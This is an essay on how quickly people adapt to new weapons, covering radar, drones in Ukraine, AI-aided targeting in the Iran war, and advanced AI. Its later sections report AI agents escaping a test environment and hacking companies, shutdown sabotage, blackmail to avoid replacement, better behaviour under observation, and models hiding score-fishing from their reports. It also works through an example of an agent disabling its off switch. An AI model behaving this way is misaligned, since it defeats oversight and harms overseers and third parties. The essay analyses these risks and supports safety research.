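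The British air defences had also been built for the wrong attack. Their designers expected bombers to fly from Germany without fighter escorts. After France fell, the bombers came from just across the Channel with escorts, and after heavy losses British pilots had to abandon the formation attacks they had practised. But the radar stations and control rooms were useful against either kind of raid. The lesson is to spend first on systems that help people notice and respond to danger, and to be slower to commit to defences that suit only one kind of attack. The American army made the same mistake as the French when it formed its nuclear battle groups in the 1950s, though the results were less serious.

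### Preparing for AI in 2026

Most current proposals for AI are of the more flexible kind. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed it.

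The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its main reason, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi, is that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools to slow everyone down together do not exist. The request is modest, like building radar stations before anyone knows when the bombers will come. In September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws went further. Their letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to coordinate at once, saying that pacing development together was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

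Time is the main difference from the 1930s. Britain needed about five years to get from the Daventry experiment to a system that worked in battle. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' software. In September 2026, he concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow their progress so that work on the risks could keep up.

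His proposals for legislation followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
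- The government could hold back the most advanced development, for example by blocking a training run that looked too dangerous.

Amodei considers a general pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already voluntarily given some outside evaluators access.

The plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had earlier attacked the September essay from the opposite direction. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell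 shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Both critics suspect Amodei, as the Soviets suspected Baruch, because the party in the lead wrote the plan. That is a good reason to give the powers to a public body and to check whether the rules favour large companies, but not to think the measures would fail. A more worrying objection comes from a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes. In it, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. If that happens in reality, tests and evaluators need to be combined with some limit on speed, as Amodei proposes.

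The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September it announced an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass stricter rules, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist.

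### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had already discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but signed nothing, as Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, recounts. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, where Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Much less of this is on paper than the headlines suggest:

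| Step | Date in 2026 | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | September | A White House fact sheet |
| Safety accord between the White House and six AI companies | September | A voluntary accord |
| Keeping AI under human control in general | November | A phrase in China's account of the talks |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | November | Nothing in the statements released after the talks |
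| Amodei's five principles | November | An essay outlining a possible law |

Amodei welcomed the incident channel, citing the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which is one government's account, not a treaty. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which was also cheap and quick to agree on. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control isn't ready to set limits on military AI, so they recommend starting with measures of this kind, which build confidence through openness.

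The military agreement is vaguer. Its main source is the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version the presidents meant. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*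 (2026).

Hill and Gerras would expect the broader version to fail in any case. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." A commander who believes that will be tempted to break an unwritten promise as soon as a war begins, as the German army got around a written one in 1915.

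## Adaptation in current wars

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In both wars, armies using drones and AI changed their methods in much less than the twenty years HERO thought normal for assimilating a weapon.

### Evolution or revolution in Ukraine

In August 2023, a year and a half into the war in Ukraine, Stephen Biddle argued that the fighting looked more like evolution than revolution. He disagreed with the many people who took burnt-out tanks as a sign that drones and guided missiles had made the tank obsolete. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with, he wrote in Military Times, whereas Germany lost 122% of its starting fleet in 1944 alone, which was possible because factories kept replacing the losses. Few people in the 1940s concluded from such losses that the tank was obsolete.

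Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. He assumed it caused 85% of Russian casualties, and used the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of the total. On those figures, Ukraine inflicted about eight casualties for every hundred rounds it fired, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He considered this a steady rise, and again attributed the lack of a sudden jump to the modern system, since both armies had spread out, hidden and dug in. They had also found technical countermeasures. The United States supplied Ukraine with HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, and by the time Biddle wrote, Russia was routinely jamming the GPS signals that guided the rockets.

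Tank loss rates alone can't show whether a military revolution has happened. An army can keep its losses down by keeping its tanks away from the front, but then the tanks no longer do their old job. Eight casualties per hundred rounds is also nearly three times the rate in the Second World War, which some people would call a large change.

Part of Biddle's argument is also out of date, because drones replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties within about two years of his article. By August 2025 Ukrainian drones caused 80% of Russian casualties and 90% of Russia's losses of tanks and armoured vehicles, according to Foreign Affairs (2025). Paul Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, wrote in June that drones had supplanted artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties, though he gave no percentage. He added that drones constantly overhead make it hard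 for either side to gather forces for an attack.

Biddle's supporters can reply that a weapon's share of casualties shows how much an army relies on it, not how deadly the war has become. Ukraine used drones to make up for shortages of artillery and infantry. Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, makes this point in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026). He accepts that drones are now the biggest killer, but thinks they have produced only stalemate. He compares them to the tank, which the Allies needed two years to combine effectively with their other forces.

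In HERO's terms, armies have adopted the drone but not yet assimilated it, which is probably the best description of the war in 2026. Specialists have not settled whether the drone amounts to a revolution. Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues were debating the question as recently as October in *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* (2026).

### One cycle of countermeasures

Small attack drones show how quickly the two sides respond to each other. In 2022 soldiers in Ukraine began fitting explosives to racing drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Both armies were flying them in large numbers by the end of 2023. The pictures and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so defenders can jam them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London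 estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, with Russian jamming a major cause.

In March 2024 Ukrainian specialists examined a Russian drone that unrolled a thin optical fibre as it flew. The fibre carries pictures and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia used these drones widely in the Kursk region from August, and Ukraine soon built its own. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees. Soldiers learned to hang nets over supply roads to catch the drones.

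Engineers found another way around jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and if the link fails, software steers the drone for the last several hundred metres. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) recounts that Ukrainian forces had begun using Bumblebee drones with this ability by early 2025, and that the drones had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. Russian specialists were soon studying captured ones.

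This software has limits too. In March 2026 Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian drone maker as saying that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets, because they are all camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies the newspaper interviewed have a person make the final decision to strike.

Armies therefore took little more than a year to go from using large numbers of radio-controlled drones to using drones that could finish an attack on their own. Smaller changes come much faster. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan cites research by Oleksandra Molloy that puts the innovation cycle in Ukraine at between a week and about three months.

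| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Typical improvement to a drone in Ukraine | One week to three months |
| From mass use of radio-controlled drones to the first fibre-optic ones | A few months |
| From the first fibre-optic drones to the Bumblebee | About a year |
| Western defence programme, from concept to deployment | Five to ten years |
| Assimilation of a major weapon, according to HERO | About twenty years |

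The comparison slightly overstates the drone makers' advantage, because a software update is a much smaller job than a new aircraft. But even an entirely new way of guiding a drone took no more than about a year, far less than the five to ten years Ruzic gives for Western programmes.

Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers work close to the soldiers and update software under fire, and Ukrainians accept risks they would otherwise refuse because their country's existence is at stake. The United States does not face that pressure and has been slow. Its Replicator programme of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. According to Scharre, Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000.

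The Pentagon can move quickly once it decides something is urgent, but that decision can take years. Roadside bombs had been killing American soldiers in Iraq for four years when Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made protection against them a priority in 2007. The military then fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half.

The war in Ukraine fits HERO's finding that armies learn to use a weapon by fighting with it. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that as many as 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. As in the First World War, faster adaptation would not necessarily have prevented those deaths, because each side soon countered the other's improvements. Both could adapt quickly for years while the front barely moved and soldiers kept dying.

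### AI in the bombing of Iran

The main American campaign against Iran lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026, though the fighting did not end completely. In November, according to Rudaw, Iran claimed its first strike on an American base in Kuwait in nearly three months. US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the campaign. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April. LatestLY reported that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said more than 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, which emerged during the fighting.

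American planners found and sorted many of these targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, from 179 sources in 2024 and more since. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, such as a vehicle, and an analyst checks the label. In the same program, the user can compare the aircraft or missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time, order the strike, and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

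In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS credits the system with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, so the software alone can't account for the increase.

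Maven also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to some reports, Claude itself suggested the first day's 1,000 targets, but Defense One (2026) considers this a misunderstanding of Claude's role as one part of a larger system. American officials maintain that people made every final decision to strike.

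It is less clear how carefully they could do so. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, the defence analyst John Arquilla calculates that about 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. The official count for the first 13 days, about 460 a day, supports his rate. But his three-minute figure would be right only if one person reviewed every target in turn. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had chosen many of the targets before the war.

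The dynamic targets are more worrying. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that people may have only a few minutes to approve one. He worried that commanders under pressure to find more targets would start rubber-stamping them.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 people killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault, according to a New York Times report in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

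American databases still listed the site as a military facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but the strike's planners did not see the note because the computer systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

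Officials have given different accounts of how much AI contributed. Those involved in the preliminary inquiry thought new technology was an unlikely cause. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI as well as old intelligence and staff cuts. Both accounts could be largely right. People had left the wrong entry in the database, but a process that produces hundreds of targets a day gives them less chance to catch it.

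In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian deaths, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war. Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Nobody can show that it would have saved the school, but its end shows that governments can undo adaptations.

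After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, again relying on Bloomberg, reported the changes in September, less than seven months after the strike, which is quick by military standards. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a wrong entry can remain until a person fixes it.

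Public accountability has taken longer. Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but the Pentagon had still not published them in September. Without a full account of this and other strikes, nobody can calculate an error rate for the campaign. Duke University's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) points out that attention has focused on one strike among more than 13,660 targets. Arquilla, however, counts nearly two dozen other schools and ten hospitals hit by air strikes, though some of those strikes may have been Israeli.

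### Two explanations of the result

Scharre and Arquilla agree that the United States did not get what it wanted from the war with Iran. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre notes that after 13,000 American strikes, the Iranian government was still in power and tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.

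Scharre thinks the United States is losing the technological lead it has long relied on. Cheap drones are available to almost everyone, and he estimates that Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones. Defence has also become far more expensive than attack. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000. The United States used roughly half its Patriots in the war. Scharre wants the military to buy cheap drones and interceptors in large numbers, secure more computing power, and experiment with AI much faster.

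Arquilla thinks the air force is using AI for the wrong job. He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, and cites Korea and Vietnam among the failures. On this view, AI sped up an American strategy that was never likely to work. He is much more hopeful about AI in small drones that support troops. He thinks such drones have helped slow Russia's daily advance in Ukraine to less than that of the British on the Somme.

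The war on Iran fits Arquilla's argument better than Scharre's in one respect. The United States had far better AI than Iran and used it on a huge scale, while Iran's drones, according to Shanahan, apparently had no AI. More AI would not obviously have changed the result. Scharre's argument is stronger on defence, where the shortage of cheap interceptors was a weakness that the military could have fixed before the war.

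Other analysts blame the politicians. Funderburke, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), describes a political objective that kept shifting and military tools that "performed well in isolation" but never served a common end. If that is right, the war is weak evidence about whether AI-aided bombing can work, because no one had settled what the bombing was meant to achieve. It also suggests that fast military adaptation can achieve only so much, since an army can learn to hit ten times as many targets while its government gets no better at deciding which wars to fight or how to end them.

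### AI under human command

The AI in these wars did narrow jobs for people who could switch it off. A Bumblebee drone steers towards a target that its pilot has chosen, and if the enemy finds a way to defeat it, engineers have to write the next version. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke alongside Shanahan, said he knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere. In Ukraine, he said, one operator might control five or perhaps ten drones at once.

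Soldiers in Ukraine have therefore been adapting to other soldiers who have new tools. How quickly they have adapted is good evidence that people can cope tactically with narrow AI, though many die in the process. It does little to show that people could cope with an AI system that has its own aims, because such a system might look for a way around each countermeasure without waiting for an engineer to find one.

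Political adaptation has been far slower. When the war on Iran began, governments had been discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for almost twelve years without agreeing on a treaty. Shanahan explained that the Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that choose their targets, although it requires two senior reviews and "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Whatever the merits of each side's position, a dispute between one company and one government is a weak substitute for a law.

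The available evidence about how AI might make larger decisions in a war comes from games. Arquilla cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI play 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Arquilla concludes that AI has no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. A model might behave differently with real missiles, since nobody dies in a game, but armies can't safely find out by using it in battle, which is how they have tested most new weapons.

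## Where advanced AI differs from earlier weapons

Several conditions helped people adapt to earlier weapons. The weapons changed slowly enough for officers and officials to study them. Even terrible failures left people alive to learn from them. The weapons could not work out for themselves how to get around a countermeasure. Governments could often control the scarce materials needed for the most dangerous ones. Every weapon also depended on people to make and use it, and those people could refuse. The record of past adaptation is a good guide to advanced AI only if these conditions still hold.

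### Time

A Maxim gun of 1884 and a machine gun of 1918 killed in much the same way, so an officer who understood one mostly understood the other. Armies could tolerate HERO's twenty-year lag partly because the weapon had changed little by the time they learned to use it. If a technology changes greatly every few months, a version may no longer matter by the time people have adapted to it.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trial and error. People could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Solving puzzles is not dangerous, but models improved this much in eight months.

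Prices are falling quickly too. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold within eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. An ability that only a few companies can afford this year may be cheap enough for almost anyone in two years.

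AI also increasingly helps to build AI. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined this at Anthropic in the autumn and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Outsiders can't check this figure properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to know how much time is left.

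The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that better AI methods change little until someone builds useful products from them and organisations learn to use those products. Each step can happen only so fast. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One flaw was that it had learned to look for patients whose doctors had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Factories had electricity for nearly forty years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if the methods improve very fast.

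Armies were also slow to adopt electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how it spread over many decades into searchlights, radio, submarine engines and the aiming of guns. Electricity also helped countries produce more of every other kind of weapon. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but had too little electrical industry to build on this lead. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows the same path, its full military effects will arrive slowly, and countries with a strong AI industry will benefit most. Armies in Ukraine and Iran have adopted AI faster than this, though only for narrow tasks.

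AI also still struggles to do research on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't work. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably read the paper.

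Kapoor's own team ran a similar test, described in a Nature news story that Huxiu republished as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The team gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on its hypotheses too early and didn't start again when a method failed. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its work two out of six and one out of six.

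AI's results on ordinary office work are more mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models scored 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In November, less than a month later, Epoch scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%, though the model still fell short of the full standard on every task.

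These tests show that AI can't yet replace researchers, but it can still speed up their work. A model that runs hundreds of experiments in a few days saves a lot of time even if people still have to choose the ideas. So the failures in Epoch's test are compatible with METR's estimate that development has roughly doubled in speed.

Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that come with adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so they consider the speed of laboratory progress much less important. That would be right about a faulty hospital tool, but the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July were still in testing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that AI companies were using internally plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without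 people knowing. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent a loss of control that begins inside a developer.

### Two forecasts of how much time is left

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All six forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

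In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a different milestone, an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, while costing no more than five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does come this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

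| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When they made the forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Who made it | Six forecasters at one organisation | A panel of experts and superforecasters |
| What has to happen | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | AI outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation |
| Expected date | 2027 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

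The two forecasts use different milestones, but that explains only part of the gap between them, because the AI Futures Project also thinks that AI better than top experts at almost everything may arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, which was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward. The project's forecast is therefore more recent, but it is also more fragile because it depends heavily on an estimate whose evidence is mostly secret.

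In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

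The AI Futures Project has predicted both faster and slower AI progress than the evidence later indicated. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, even the project's model with the fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's report implies it had by November.

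*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes like this one come more from different readings of history than from technical facts. It points out that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. This is a fair warning against extrapolating from past trends, but people can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research today, and METR has tried.

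People have 24 years if the panel is right about 2050, a little more than HERO's normal lag, but only about one year if the AI Futures Project is right. Even the panel's figures imply a considerable chance of having less time than that lag. Its experts gave a 25% chance of the milestone coming by 2039 if it comes this century. Multiplied by the 80% chance that it does, this gives roughly a one in five chance of having thirteen years or less.

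### Learning from failure

HERO found that armies learned to handle new weapons by fighting with them, and AI companies also learn much of what they know from failures. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI took a week to notice, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). Nobody died, and OpenAI could pause its training and learn from the mistake.

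A similar warning came in May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators responded with new limits, such as automatic pauses in trading when prices move too fast. Adaptation ought to work this way, and people could do the same after many kinds of AI accident.

When a prototype aircraft crashes, engineers can apply what they learn to the next one. A permanent loss of control over an AI system would be different. If the system has copied itself to computers that nobody can find, or can stop people from cutting its power, people may understand exactly what went wrong and still be unable to fix it.

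Optimists can plausibly argue that weaker systems will make clumsy escape attempts first, and that people will catch them and developers will fix the problem long before any system is capable enough to succeed. The July incident supports this argument, but developers can only fix the failures they find. Suppose that of every hundred dangerous tendencies in AI models, eighty are easy to detect and twenty are hard, and that testing removes 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Only 24 are left, so incidents become much rarer, but 16 of those 24 are hard to detect. Developers who see fewer incidents may conclude that their models are safer than they are.

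People also have to act on a warning, which the US Air Force was slow to do after the accident in North Carolina. A week's delay in noticing an escape is tolerable if the agent is only trying to raise its test score, but it might be long enough to lose control of a much more capable system.

### A weapon that can respond

Earlier weapons couldn't look for ways around the defenses and safeguards people built, but an advanced AI might. Trenches protected soldiers from machine guns for years because enemy officers, rather than the guns themselves, had to find a way around them. Similarly, a nuclear warhead doesn't try to bypass its lock.

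An AI system that plans can respond to a countermeasure by itself. It predicts what various actions would lead to and chooses the one that looks best for its goal. If people put an obstacle in its way, such as an off switch, it plans again with the obstacle included. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and estimates a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.7 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch without any other consequences. It would therefore choose to disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death or desire for power.

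The developer could subtract points for touching the switch, and any penalty above 0.3 would solve the problem in this example. But real language models get their tendencies from training, not from a score that people can edit. Nobody can yet reliably identify those tendencies by inspecting a model, so researchers run experiments to see what models do.

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. In the experiment, each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. Palisade had told the models to let this happen. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program anyway in 7 of 100 runs, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. Without the instruction to allow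 the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. In Palisade's later tests of newer models, one model resisted in 97% of runs in one setup, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The models may simply have been confused about which instruction took priority, since the researchers had asked them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the models stopped resisting. This is good evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation, but it is less reassuring about safety in practice, because people often give conflicting instructions without realising it.

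A second experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave sixteen models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Direct instructions not to do such things made blackmail much less common but did not stop it.

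Lynch and colleagues designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no case of such blackmail in real use, so we can't infer from the percentages how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. More worryingly, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use than they seem.

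The models in both experiments are old, but similar behaviour turned up in Epoch AI's test last October, where nobody was trying to provoke it. When the two models could not find a better training method, they repeated almost the same training until luck produced a higher score. Claude Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned it only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left it out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way people had to check everything by hand.

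Models can also plan against an opponent. In Kenneth Payne's crisis games, models played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers, and nearly all the games went nuclear. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models sometimes signaled one thing and did another. None ever surrendered or made a concession, even when losing badly. OpenAI's model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

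Payne's study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), is limited by its small sample of twenty-one games between three models. The list of moves offered many nuclear options, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The models may also have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Even so, the games show that current models can deceive an opponent and change their plans in response to its moves.

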